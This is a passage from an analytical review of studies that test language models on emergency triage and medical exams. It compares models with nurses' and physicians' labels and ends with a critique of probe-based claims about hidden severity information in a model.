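Newer medical models show more consistent gains, mostly on exams. In *Fully Open Meditron*, Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six general models on medical questions, invented cases and material from guidelines. Every model's average score over five medical tests rose, by 0.7 to 12.8 points, and the two smallest models gained the most. Well over half of the largest gain came from PubMedQA, a test whose questions are answered yes, no or maybe. The model with that gain had scored 37.6% on PubMedQA before fine-tuning, not far above guessing, so part of what it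 learned may have been to answer in the required form.

The same study compared Google's general model Gemma-3-27B with its medical version, MedGemma-27B. MedGemma scored 86.1% on the MedQA exam, against 76.2% for Gemma. On HealthBench, where graders apply criteria written by physicians to open-ended answers about health, MedGemma scored slightly lower, at 55.9 against 57.5. Another language model did the grading in this case, so a gap of 1.6 points is weak evidence that medical training did harm. The results do suggest that a gain of about ten points on an exam need not lead to better health advice.

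Medical training material may also contain too few emergencies for models to learn much about them. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used a language model to label the public medical questions they had collected, and it classed only 8.6% as life-threatening. Their invented cases raised that share to 31.8%, but they don't report a separate score for urgent patients in their main results.

Aljohani and colleagues tested medical models on triage but did not compare them with the models they were built from. When given case summaries, a 27-billion-parameter MedGemma disagreed with the nurses in 45.5% of cases, almost exactly the same rate as the general-purpose Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters. MedLLaMA2-7B disagreed in 82.9%.

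### Fine-tuning on one hospital's triage records

Training directly on triage records has a much larger effect. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, fine-tuning raised all eight open models to between 62.6% and 66.0%, and seven of them beat Sonnet 4.5's zero-shot score. The 1-billion-parameter model rose from 29.4% to 65.3%, higher than the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model.

The models may have converged because they learned how this hospital's nurses assign levels. The training set held about 1,250 patients, and the models went through it three times. A small model is unlikely to close so large a gap in medical knowledge with so few cases, but it could quickly learn that these nurses almost never use levels 4 and 5 for such patients, and which details tend to separate their level 2 cases from their level 3 cases.

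The patient histories in the records come from discharge notes, which doctors write after triage, so the models were given an account that the triage nurse did not have. The researchers also left out patients marked as deceased, which probably removed some of the clearest emergencies.

Fine-tuning did improve one result that matters for patient safety, the identification of level-1 patients, who need immediate life-saving treatment. After one of the fine-tuning methods, Mistral identified 8 of the 33 level-1 patients in the test set, while Sonnet 4.5 identified none. Sonnet placed 30 of them at level 2, the level for high-risk patients, and 3 at level 3. With only 33 patients, Mistral's true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere between 13% and 41%.

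Aljohani and colleagues used far more data, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on records of about 117,000 visits to the children's hospital and 245 cases from the ESI handbook. The model's disagreement with the nurses fell from 51.7% to 25.9%. The table compares this result with that of GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model without such training. All figures are percentages of the whole test set.

| Model | Any disagreement with the nurse | Level-2 child graded 3, 4 or 5 | Level 3–5 child graded 1 or 2 |
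|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, zero-shot | 51.7 | 11.4 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 25.9 | 6.3 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 57.0 | 2.3 | 27.6 |

GPT-4o disagreed with the nurses more than twice as often as the fine-tuned model, but it made the most dangerous kind of error about a third as often, in roughly 8 children compared with 22. The tradeoff was that it assigned more than a quarter of all the children to level 1 or 2 when the nurse had chosen a less urgent level. Which model is better depends on how a department weighs a missed emergency against a crowded queue, so it can't be judged from the rate of disagreement alone.

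A model needs little medical knowledge to copy the nurses' labels. After training on labelled examples, a random forest (a set of simple decision trees, not a language model) disagreed with the nurses in 33.0% of cases on the same children. That rate is much closer to the fine-tuned Qwen's than to GPT-4o's, although the random forest gave a level-2 child too low a priority in 10.5% of cases.

A fine-tuned model can match nurses' triage labels and still miss a dangerous condition. Suppose that nurses at one hospital usually place adults under 40 with chest pain at level 3, and a model fine-tuned on their records learns to do the same. If one of these patients has a torn aorta and both the nurse and the model choose level 3, the test marks the model correct. A general model that chose the more urgent level 2 would be marked wrong. At a second hospital, where nurses place these patients at level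 2, the fine-tuned model's score would fall, although the patients would be just as ill.

When physicians reviewed the first 100 of the children's cases, they agreed with the level the nurse had assigned in 74%. The fine-tuned model agreed with the nurses at almost the same rate, so some of its agreement may consist of copied mistakes. Aljohani and colleagues warn of this problem and are building a test based on patients' outcomes.

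A French study points to an even wider gap between nurses and experts. Lansiaux (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments*, had three senior emergency physicians in Lille regrade 657 patients without seeing the nurses' grades. Against the physicians' consensus, the nurses had an F1 score of 0.303, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of patients placed at a triage level who belong there with the share of patients who belong there who were placed at it.

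That figure may be unreliable, because for each level the article lists the same number of patients for the nurses as for the physicians, which would be an odd coincidence if they disagreed so much. Its best system, which included a fine-tuned French language model, reached an F1 of 0.900 but had overfitted, meaning that it graded its training cases far better than new ones. Only four of the patients were in the most urgent class.

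A researcher would have to train a model at one hospital, test it at another and judge it by what happened to the patients to show that fine-tuning teaches a model to recognise when a patient is in danger. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Aljohani and colleagues did this.

### What closed models may already have been taught

The comparison between general and medical models assumes that the general ones have had no special medical training. Outsiders can't check that for most leading models.

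Developers can include medical teaching in post-training in several ways. They may pay physicians to write example answers, or include medical exam questions among the examples that teach a model to follow instructions. They may also ask physicians to compare pairs of answers, then train the model to produce the kind they prefer. If physicians regularly prefer the answer that sends a patient with chest pain to hospital, the model will learn to do the same. Its sensitivity will rise, but it may be no better at telling a heart attack from a pulled muscle.

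Access to a model's weights does not show whether its training included medical examples. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues checked what developers had released for the general models behind several medical ones, including pretraining and post-training data. Developers had released the weights of Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 3 but not their training data, and had released neither for Gemini. The small models that Zhang and colleagues tested had all already been trained to follow instructions, so even the zero-shot scores by size may reflect medical examples as well as broad text.

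The developers of Apertus, OLMo 2 and EuroLLM have published their training data, so anyone can search it for triage cases or physicians' answers. Before any medical fine-tuning by Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 answered 66.2% of MedQA questions correctly, and the 70-billion-parameter Apertus answered 60.6%. Gemma-3-27B, whose training data are undisclosed, answered 76.2%. Running a triage test on OLMo 2 or Apertus after pretraining and again after post-training could separate what the model learned from broad text from what it learned in its developer's later training.

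## Tests on hospital emergency records

A fine-tuned model can do well by copying one hospital's habits, so tests of models not trained on triage records are better evidence of what models learn from general text. Researchers have given such models the records of many thousands of emergency patients and compared the answers with the urgency levels that hospital staff assigned. The study that first drew wide attention to models' ability to recognise emergencies presented two patients at a time.

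### Choosing the sicker of two patients

Williams and colleagues drew 10,000 pairs of visits from 251,401 adult visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco, between 2012 and January 2023. The two patients in each pair had different ESI levels, with 1,000 pairs for each of the ten possible combinations. For each patient, GPT-4 received the reason for the visit, the history of the illness and the answers to routine questions about other symptoms, all taken from the emergency doctor's first note. The text included no vital signs or examination findings. The model had to say which of the two patients was more acutely ill.

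GPT-4 chose the patient with the more urgent ESI level in 89% of pairs and GPT-3.5 did so in 84%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A resident physician (a doctor still in specialist training) read the same text for 500 of the pairs and got 86% right, while GPT-4 got 88% of those right, a difference small enough to be chance. The resident, who was the study's lead author, had two years of general medical training, so the result does not show that GPT-4 would match an experienced triage nurse.

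The table shows the percentage of pairs that each model ranked correctly. The last column shows an estimate of how often each combination of levels would occur if patients with different levels were paired at random, based on the mix of levels in the 21 Californian emergency departments that Sax and colleagues studied.

| ESI levels compared | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Share of pairs in the Californian mix |
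|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (immediate) and 2 (emergent) | 83 | 86 | under 1% |
| 2 (emergent) and 3 (urgent) | 71 | 75 | 39% |
| 3 (urgent) and 4 (less urgent) | 74 | 85 | 44% |
| 4 (less urgent) and 5 (nonurgent) | 58 | 68 | under 1% |
| 1 and 3 | 93 | 95 | 1% |
| 2 and 4 | 88 | 95 | 12% |
| 3 and 5 | 81 | 92 | 2% |
| 1 and 4 | 98 | 99 | under 1% |
| 2 and 5 | 92 | 98 | under 1% |
| 1 and 5 | 98 | 100 | under 1% |

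In the test, six out of ten pairs were two or more levels apart, and GPT-4 got nearly all of those right. Such pairs are much rarer among real patients, most of whom are at levels 2 to 4. When Williams and colleagues weighted the results by their own hospital's mix of patients, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 89% to 83%. Weighting by the Californian mix also gives 83% for GPT-4, and it lowers GPT-3.5's accuracy from 84% to 75%. The balanced test therefore made the gap between the two models look smaller than it would be in practice.

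Williams and colleagues describe comparing levels 4 and 5 as GPT-4's only significant weakness, but confusing those levels would seldom hurt anyone. The 75% accuracy for levels 2 and 3 is more worrying, because that boundary separates high-risk patients from those who can wait. Some of those errors were probably unavoidable, because GPT-4 did not have the vital signs that can move a patient from level 3 to level 2.

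### From ranking patients to setting a level

The pairs test supports a narrower claim than "GPT-4 can triage", because doctors wrote the notes after a nurse had set the triage level. The notes could therefore contain facts the nurse never had, and may also reveal what the doctor suspected. For example, a doctor worried about a torn aorta will ask whether the pain moved to the back and write down the answer.

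The test also left out pairs of patients with the same ESI level, though a department with one free bed still has to choose between them. In the Californian mix, two patients picked at random would have the same level about 45% of the time. Williams and colleagues note that the best answer may sometimes be "neither patient", which GPT-4 could not give.

Ranking patients is also easier than assigning each one a level, because it needs no cut-off. A model that graded every patient at levels 3, 4 and 5 one level too urgent would still rank those patients perfectly against each other, but would give the wrong level to about 82% of the adults in the Californian departments. Williams and colleagues suggest that assigning levels might nevertheless be easier for a model than comparing pairs, because ESI is a set of explicit steps and developers train models to follow instructions.

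In an Israeli study, GPT-4 had trouble assigning Emergency Severity Index (ESI) levels, at least without the index's steps in its prompt. *Evaluating Large Language Model‐Assisted Emergency Triage* (Ben Haim, Saban and colleagues, 2024) used the records of 100 consecutive adults who came to the Sheba Medical Center near Tel Aviv. GPT-4, three senior nurses and a senior emergency physician each graded the same records. The prompt did not explain ESI and asked for a number with no other text, so GPT-4 could not reason through the case in writing before answering.

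GPT-4 placed 58 of the 100 patients at level 2, while the physician placed 19 there. Its kappa with the physician was 0.10, compared with 0.20 to 0.30 for the three nurses. If these kappas are unweighted, GPT-4 matched the physician's exact level for about 40% of patients, and the nurses matched it for about 63% to 72%. The nurses' kappas are low despite this agreement because nearly all patients were at level 3, so two raters would often agree by chance.

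Two years after the San Francisco study, some of the same researchers repeated the pairs test in children. *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage* (Narang, Addo and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from August 2025, on 114,052 pairs in roughly the natural mix. The model chose the more urgent child in only 73% of pairs, even though, unlike GPT-4, it received vital signs and guidance from the ESI handbook. GPT-4 had chosen the more urgent adult in 83% of pairs at the natural mix.

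Half of the children's pairs matched a level-3 child with a level-4 child, and the model got 65% of those right. More surprisingly, it got only 61% right when a level-1 child was paired with a level-2 child. GPT-4 got 86% right on the same comparison in adults. The two studies used different models, instructions and patients, so we can't tell which of these caused the drop. Narang and colleagues suspect that general training text contains less about children than about adults.

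### Grading thousands of patients

The largest published test of triage-level assignment used records from AHEPA University General Hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general-purpose models on 39,375 visits from June 2024 to July 2025. Each model received the patient's age and symptoms in English, along with vital signs and level of consciousness when recorded. The reference standard was the ESI level that one of 25 emergency physicians assigned when the patient arrived.

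In the table, a negative average error means the model graded patients as more urgent than the physicians did. The last column shows the share of visits the researchers dropped because the model's output was invalid.

| Model | QWK | Exact matches (%) | Average error, in levels | Dropped visits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 0.467 | 59.4 | −0.22 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.465 | 43.6 | −0.38 | 2.5 |
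| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.402 | 48.0 | −0.46 | 3.8 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.304 | 36.7 | −0.67 | 7.6 |
| Grok 4 | 0.261 | 34.2 | −0.74 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.258 | 39.5 | −0.26 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 0.176 | 40.1 | −0.15 | 3.8 |

Claude Sonnet 4's QWK is about 0.467 in the abstract but 0.402 in the detailed results. The lower figure fits the study's direct comparison, in which Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.074 below DeepSeek.

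DeepSeek and Gemini had almost the same QWK, although DeepSeek matched the physicians' level far more often. Gemini probably made many errors of one level, which quadratic weights penalise only lightly. GPT-5 Instant had the smallest average error and more exact matches than Qwen or Grok, but the lowest QWK, so its errors must have been large and partly cancelled out.

Dropping visits with invalid outputs helped DeepSeek most. If those visits counted as failures, its exact-match rate would fall from 59.4% to about 54%, which is still the best result. The researchers also dropped a visit when the model named a clinic that did not exist, even if the model assigned the right ESI level.

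The models were worst at identifying the patients who needed the most urgent care. The same request asked each model to choose one of 15 destinations, including ordinary specialties, a shock room and a fast track for minor cases. Claude Sonnet 4, the best model at this task, had an F1 score of 0.872 for ophthalmology but 0.185 for the shock room, where it often chose internal medicine instead. It may still have recognised that those patients were seriously ill, because it could name only one destination, and a patient with severe pneumonia belongs in internal medicine by type of illness and in the shock room by urgency.

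GPT-5 Instant did so badly that poor medical knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It predicted admission for fewer than 25% of the patients whom physicians admitted and about 15% of those they did not. Nedos and colleagues gave every model the same prompt, which said to apply ESI but did not explain the rules. The prompt also asked for three answers per patient in a format that could be pasted into a spreadsheet, with the clinic's name in Greek capitals. If the models graded many patients in one reply, some answers may have ended up next to the wrong patient. The study therefore measures how well each model performed with this particular prompt, and a better one might have changed the ranking.

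In a German study, *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) tested models on the records of all 16,107 adults who walked into one university emergency department between October 2023 and February 2024. The records contained a coded complaint, vital signs and any notes the triage nurse had added. The models' agreement with the nurses' Emergency Severity Index levels ranged from a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.18 to 0.75. Only one set-up got above moderate agreement, and it had the model work through the triage decision in structured steps. Benning and colleagues conclude that this kind of prompting appears to matter more than a model's size or design.

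This result supports the idea that ESI's explicit steps suit a language model. It is weaker evidence that models learn to judge severity from broad training text, since the steps supply part of the judgement. The test also included no ambulance patients, who tend to be sicker.

The German models' stated confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Benning and colleagues prompted the models for their confidence and calculated the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. It ranged from 10 to 36 percentage points, and most models were overconfident. A model with a 36-point gap might state 90% confidence in answers that are right 54% of the time. A hospital could not safely use such figures to decide which patients a nurse should check again. In 23% of cases, the answers also varied substantially when the researchers repeated the request.

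All of these tests used completed records. Srirag and colleagues found that agreement falls when models receive a case as an unfolding conversation instead.

### Diagnosis from the same kind of record

Models have done better at diagnosing emergency patients. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) used 76 real cases from the emergency department of the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Two experienced physicians and two OpenAI models from 2024, o1 and GPT-4o, listed possible diagnoses at three stages of each visit. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing whether a physician or a model had written them, and could rarely tell. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a list contained the correct diagnosis or one very close to it.

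| Stage of the visit | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1 | 55.3 | 50.0 |
| First examination by an emergency doctor | 72.4 | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6 | 78.9 | 69.7 |

The gap was widest at triage, when staff know least about the patient. This result is notable for a general-purpose model, but it comes from one hospital, and the two scoring physicians gave the same score only 54% of the time.

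However, a list of possible diagnoses can include the right one without showing whether the patient needs treatment within minutes, and a nurse can see that someone is dying without knowing why. Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency decisions often depend less on naming the disease than on triage, immediate treatment and where the patient should go next. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, told the journalist Narang (2026) in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* that the study validated the models' diagnostic performance, but that deploying them would not necessarily make a difference to patients.

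Another experiment in the Boston study tested the recognition of emergencies more directly. For each of 18 teaching cases, it measured how many diagnoses from a list of those too dangerous to miss appeared in the answers given at triage. An early version of o1 named a median of 92% of the listed diagnoses. This was not significantly better than GPT-4, senior physicians or residents, so the model's lead in general diagnosis did not clearly extend to dangerous conditions. However, 18 cases may have been too few to detect a modest advantage.

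Zhang and colleagues also found a gap between a model's skill at diagnosis and its skill at triage. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had placed no level-1 patient at level 1, gave three possible diagnoses for each patient, and at least one matched the discharge diagnosis in 84% of cases. Using discharge notes probably made diagnosis easier, and another language model judged the matches.

Models released since mid-2026 may do better, but a search found no test of them on hospital emergency records. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 on 50 vignettes about urological emergencies such as a twisted testicle. The researchers wrote the vignettes and included misleading clues in some. Written cases can test whether a model recognises the warning signs, but they don't reproduce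 the gaps and irrelevant details of real notes.

### When a model and a nurse disagree

Suppose a nurse puts a man with abdominal pain at level 3 and a model puts him at level 2, which is more urgent. The model may have given too much weight to a harmless symptom, or the nurse may have missed a dangerous one. Or both may have assessed him equally well, but the hospital reserves level 2 for sicker patients than the model does. A score based on the nurse's level counts all three as errors by the model.

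Sax and colleagues used later events to judge whether nurses in the Californian departments had triaged patients correctly. By this standard, the nurses mistriaged the patient in 32.2% of adult visits, usually by over-triage (28.9% of visits).

That total relies heavily on hindsight, because a nurse may have had good reason to expect a patient to need more resources than the patient used. Sax and colleagues counted the more serious errors separately. About 1.1% of visits were seriously under-triaged, mostly patients at level 3 or 4 who needed a life-saving or similarly critical treatment. In another 7.0% of visits, patients at level 2 or 3 used no resources.

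Low blood sugar was a frequent cause of missed emergencies. About half of the under-triaged level-3 patients who needed a critical drug received concentrated glucose. More than half of those given glucose were taking insulin or a tablet that lowers blood sugar. A model could use that clue if the triage record included a medication list.

Nurses also miss some of the most dangerous conditions. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, examined 5,929 patients with a bleed around the brain, a torn aorta or a major heart attack. Nurses had placed 39% of the patients with brain bleeds, 30% with a torn aorta and 16% with heart attacks at level 3 or a less urgent level. The study's overall under-triage rate, 36.7%, is higher than the combined share of patients at those levels, partly because it also counts heart attack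 patients at level 2 who reached the catheter laboratory (where doctors reopen blocked arteries) within an hour.

These errors delayed chest scans, which doctors ordered after 46 minutes for under-triaged patients with a torn aorta, compared with 37 minutes for correctly triaged ones. Only 48% of patients with a torn aorta had chest pain as one of their two main complaints, which helps explain why nurses under-triaged some of them. A model that has learned to associate the condition with chest pain could miss the same patients.

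Triage labels are even less reliable for children. MDedge reported on a study of more than a million children's visits in the same Californian health system, in which nurses triaged 34.1% correctly, over-triaged 58.5% and under-triaged 7.4%. GPT-5-mini's score of 73% on pairs of children therefore partly measures agreement with unreliable labels.

Some errors still seem to originate in the model. When Narang and colleagues paired an infant with an adolescent, the model identified the more urgent patient 89% of the time if it was the infant and 52% of the time if it was the adolescent. Earlier research had found that clinicians also tend to over-triage younger children and under-triage older ones. But the labels already contain that bias, so the model's bias towards younger children must be even stronger than the staff's.

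Local custom leads hospitals to assign triage levels differently. Across the 21 Californian departments, the under-triage rate varied threefold and the over-triage rate 2.5-fold, although all of them used the same version of ESI. At the Israeli hospital, the nurses on duty had put 91 of the 100 patients at level 3, while the four senior clinicians who graded the records for Ben Haim and colleagues each put between 61 and 86 there. A program that always answered "3" would have matched 91% of the nurses' labels.

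An experiment in Hong Kong suggests that local practice can matter a great deal in triage. Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, tested DeepSeek-V3 on 236 records from one hospital, using Hong Kong's five-category triage scale. Two senior nurses graded each case from the information available at triage, and a third settled disagreements. With only the category definitions and instructions for reasoning, the model matched the nurses' final grade in 54% of cases. This rose to 80% when the model could look up relevant parts of the local guideline and similar cases from 3,000 other visits to the hospital.

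The model's weights did not change between the two tests, so its general medical knowledge was the same in both. The guideline added information about how this hospital separates its triage categories, although it also contains some medical advice. When Wong and Wong merged the five categories into three bands, over-triage fell from 68 patients to 30, while under-triage barely changed, from 4 patients to 3. Much of the apparent excess caution was therefore a mismatch with local practice.

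How carefully patients are labelled may also matter. DeepSeek-V3 had a QWK of about 0.50 without the look-up in an earlier pilot, which used the labels staff had routinely assigned. It had a QWK of 0.80 in the main test, which used grades agreed by senior nurses. However, the two tests used different patients, and the main test included extra patients from the rare categories, which can raise QWK, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from better labels.

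Wong and Wong describe the model with the look-up as comparable to experts because its QWK of 0.90 was slightly higher than the 0.89 between the two senior nurses. This comparison favours the model because they measured the nurses against each other but the model against the final grade, which is likely to contain fewer mistakes than either nurse's own grades. For example, if two nurses each grade 90% of patients correctly and never make a mistake on the same patient, they agree with each other on 80% of patients, but each would agree with a perfect reference standard on 90%.

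### Checks against what happened later

Models and nurses can both be judged against patients' later outcomes. Williams and colleagues checked the ESI labels this way and found that patients with more urgent levels were more likely to be admitted to hospital and to die within 30 days of admission. The levels therefore reflected patients' actual risk, but they did not check GPT-4's choices against these outcomes.

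Narang and colleagues checked the model's choices using pairs in which one child had a worse outcome than the other. When one child was admitted and the other went home, GPT-5-mini chose the admitted child in 85% of pairs, while staff-assigned ESI levels identified that child in 91%. The model did at least as well as ESI at identifying which child spent longer in intensive care and which child died within 30 days, though only 217 pairs involved a death. The model agreed with the staff on 73% of pairs, but it was about as good as they were at identifying the children in most danger.

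The model was given notes written after triage, which was an advantage. Every pair also contained children with different ESI levels, so the test left out pairs in which nurses had given both children the same level and one later worsened. A second opinion would be most useful in those cases.

Wong and Wong had follow-up information for 226 of their patients. They counted 130 as seriously ill because these patients had signs of life-threatening illness, received substantial urgent treatment or were admitted to hospital. They counted the other 96 as mildly ill. The table compares the levels that nurses originally assigned with those from the model.

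| Who or what graded the patients | Seriously ill patients put in the two least urgent categories (of 130) | Mildly ill patients put in the three most urgent categories (of 96) |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses at the original visit | 13 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3, instructions only | 8 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with local guideline and stored cases | 6 | 19 |

With instructions only, DeepSeek-V3 often disagreed with the senior nurses' grades, yet it sent fewer seriously ill patients to the slow queue than the nurses on duty had. It also sent 12 more patients with mild illness to the faster queues. With local information, it still sent fewer seriously ill patients to the slow queue, and its over-triage was almost the same as that of the nurses on duty. The difference between 13 and 6 missed patients is larger than chance would easily produce, but the difference between 13 and 8 could well be luck.

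The study defines "seriously ill" broadly, including anyone who received intravenous drugs or stayed in hospital, and a nurse's original grade may have influenced both decisions. Only 13 of the 130 patients met the stricter definition of life-threatening illness, which covered death, emergency surgery and severely abnormal vital signs. The nurses and both versions of the model put all 13 in the two most urgent categories. Some of those patients may have qualified because of vital signs taken at triage, which would have made them easy to spot.

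## Severity information inside the model

Some models tested on hospital records, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, extracted more information from a case than their urgency grades reflected. With open models, researchers can look for such information directly in the numbers a model computes between reading a case and writing its answer.

### Activations, probes and features

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token and passes them to the next layer. The activations change with the text, although the model's parameters stay fixed after training. Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose open model from Alibaba, has 28 layers, each of which computes 3,584 activations per token. A word's activations also depend on the words before it, so "fade" has different activations after "the spots didn't" than after "the spots began to".

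The raw numbers mean nothing to a human reader. A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read one chosen property from them. The researcher runs the model on cases with known labels, such as "emergency" and "not an emergency", records the activations, and finds the weights that best separate the two groups. For a list of activations $\mathbf{h}$, the probe's estimated probability of an emergency is

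$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b)}}$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ contains one weight per activation and $b$ is a constant. Suppose a model had only two activations, with weights of 2 and −1, and $b$ was zero. A case with activations of 1.5 and 0.5 would have a weighted sum of 2.5, which gives a probability of 92%. A case with activations of 0.2 and 1.4 would have a sum of −1, which gives 27%. The model itself does not change, and the researcher tests the probe on cases left out of its training.

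The usual measure of a probe's performance is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen emergency higher than a randomly chosen non-emergency, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Unlike a probe, which can only find a property that someone has labelled, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each active feature adds its own fixed pattern to the rebuilt activations. *PSF-Med* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features on a medical model, and about 77 of them were active on a typical token.

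Researchers name a feature by looking at the text that activates it. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) describes one labelled "Taste Sensations", which activated on a sentence about losing taste at the front of the tongue after nerve damage. These names are interpretations, and a feature that activates on medical text does not necessarily track how ill the patient is.

### Hazards that a probe finds and the answers miss

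In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) used a probe to test whether Qwen 2.5 7B holds information about danger that its answers leave out. They gave the model 400 short cases, of which physicians had labelled 144 hazardous and 256 harmless. The model had to say in its own words whether each case contained a clinical hazard and what to do about it. A program then searched the answers for phrases such as "call 911" and "same day".

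By this measure, Qwen flagged 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and 40 of the 256 harmless cases. A probe trained on layer 23 activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues subtract 45.1% from 98.2% and report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its behaviour.

Many of these hazards are not emergencies. A physician wrote 132 of them, and 37 concern privacy or whether patients take their prescribed medicines. Only about a third fall under headings that are clearly emergencies, such as anaphylaxis (a life-threatening allergic reaction), obstetric emergencies and children's overdoses, so a model that never mentions a privacy problem may still be good at recognising a heart attack.

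The program also missed some warnings because it searched for wording addressed to the patient, such as "call your doctor", while Qwen often advised staff to contact the patient's healthcare provider. A refined version of the program credited Qwen with flagging 105 of the 144 hazards (73%).

Subtracting a sensitivity from an AUROC also exaggerates the gap, because AUROC depends only on how a score ranks the cases, while sensitivity also depends on the cut-off for raising an alarm. Suppose a model estimates a 40% risk for every hazard and a 10% risk for every harmless case, and recommends action only above 50%. Its estimates have an AUROC of 1, but its recommendations have a sensitivity of zero. Basu and colleagues' method would give a gap of 100 points, although the only problem is a badly chosen cut-off.

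In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose models to estimate the probability that the patient in each of 576 vignettes needed emergency care. The estimates had AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99. In an earlier test on the same vignettes, OpenAI's consumer service ChatGPT Health had caught only about 48% of the emergencies, with false alarms in about 10% of the other cases. GPT-5-mini, which reportedly ran the service at the time, was one of the models with a high AUROC. Asking it for a probability was therefore enough to obtain the severity information, without a probe. The service's threshold for recommending emergency care does not fully explain the emergencies it missed, since GPT-5-mini's estimates would have caught more at the same rate of false alarms.

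A fairer comparison uses sensitivity for both the probe and Qwen's answers. The layer-23 probe classified 96.25% of the 400 cases correctly, so it made 15 errors. Even if all 15 were missed hazards, its sensitivity would be about 90%. Qwen's answers under the refined program had a sensitivity of 73%, so the gap is at least 17 points.

But the probe was trained on 320 labelled cases before each round of testing, while Qwen answered zero-shot. The probe could therefore learn what these physicians counted as a hazard, including the privacy problems. Part of the remaining gap may reflect that training rather than information present in Qwen but missing from its answers.

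The gap between the probe and the model's own output can disappear when both have to answer the same narrow question. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) asked Qwen 2.5 7B whether proposed answers to medical exam questions were correct. They compared a probe trained on the model's activations with the probability that the model gave to the word "Yes", and the AUROCs differed by no more than 0.01. The test was about correctness rather than urgency, but it used the same model as Basu and colleagues.

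### How much the source of a case gives away

A probe can also score well by detecting where a case came from. Half of Basu and colleagues' cases were vignettes written by a physician, and half were real messages about patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The share of cases with hazards differed greatly between the two halves.

| Source | Hazards | Harmless cases |
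|---|---|---|
| Written by a physician | 132 | 68 |
| Real messages | 12 | 188 |

Consider a classifier that knows nothing about medicine and gives every physician-written case a score of 1 and every real message a score of 0. If we pair each hazard with each harmless case, the hazard gets the higher score in 67.3% of pairs and the two tie in 30.5%. Counting ties as half gives

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1 + \frac{132}{144} - \frac{68}{256}}{2} \approx 0.83$$

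A probe could therefore reach 0.83 just by telling a physician's prose from an everyday message, which differ in length, vocabulary and layout.

However, the probe must have used something besides source, at least in the physician's own cases. An AUROC of 0.982 means that it ranked about 1.8% of the pairs wrongly. Source could not help rank the 24.3% of pairs in which the physician wrote both cases. Even if all the errors were in those pairs, the probe would still have ranked about 92% of them correctly. The overall AUROC is weaker evidence about the real messages. Pairs of two real messages make up only 6.1% of the total, so the AUROC among them could be as low as about 0.70 without lowering the overall figure below 0.982.

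The probe may have relied mostly on vocabulary. Its AUROC was already 0.964 in the earliest layer that Basu and colleagues examined, and never fell below the 0.954 of layer 3. The remaining layers raised it by less than 0.03. In the early layers, the model has done little to combine details from across a case. The probe also averaged the activations over all the tokens, so its input in those layers is close to a summary of which words the case contains.

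Vocabulary can be real evidence of danger, since "wheeze" and "swollen lips" are both words and warning signs. A classifier that counts words could use them too, though, without any language model. Several controls would help separate severity from source and style:

- Train and test the probe on the physician's cases alone, and then on real messages alone. This holds the source constant, but would need many more than 12 real hazards.
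- Rewrite each physician-written case as an everyday message, and each message as a formal case. A probe that reads severity should give both versions a similar score.
- Change one detail that reverses the urgency and leave the rest of the wording alone, for example by letting the spots fade under the glass. The score should then change.
- Train a word-counting classifier on the same cases. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the model has worked anything out.

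*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) shows how much such controls can matter. The study tested whether 22 open models hold information about the strength of the evidence behind a medical claim. When asked directly, the models named the right one of four grades 22% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Probes on the same models' activations were right 47% of the time. Once the controls are added, this gap is no longer clear evidence that the models contain this information but fail to report it.

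| Classifier and test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe, all sources mixed (median of 22 models) | 0.718 |
| Word-counting classifier, same claims | 0.789 |
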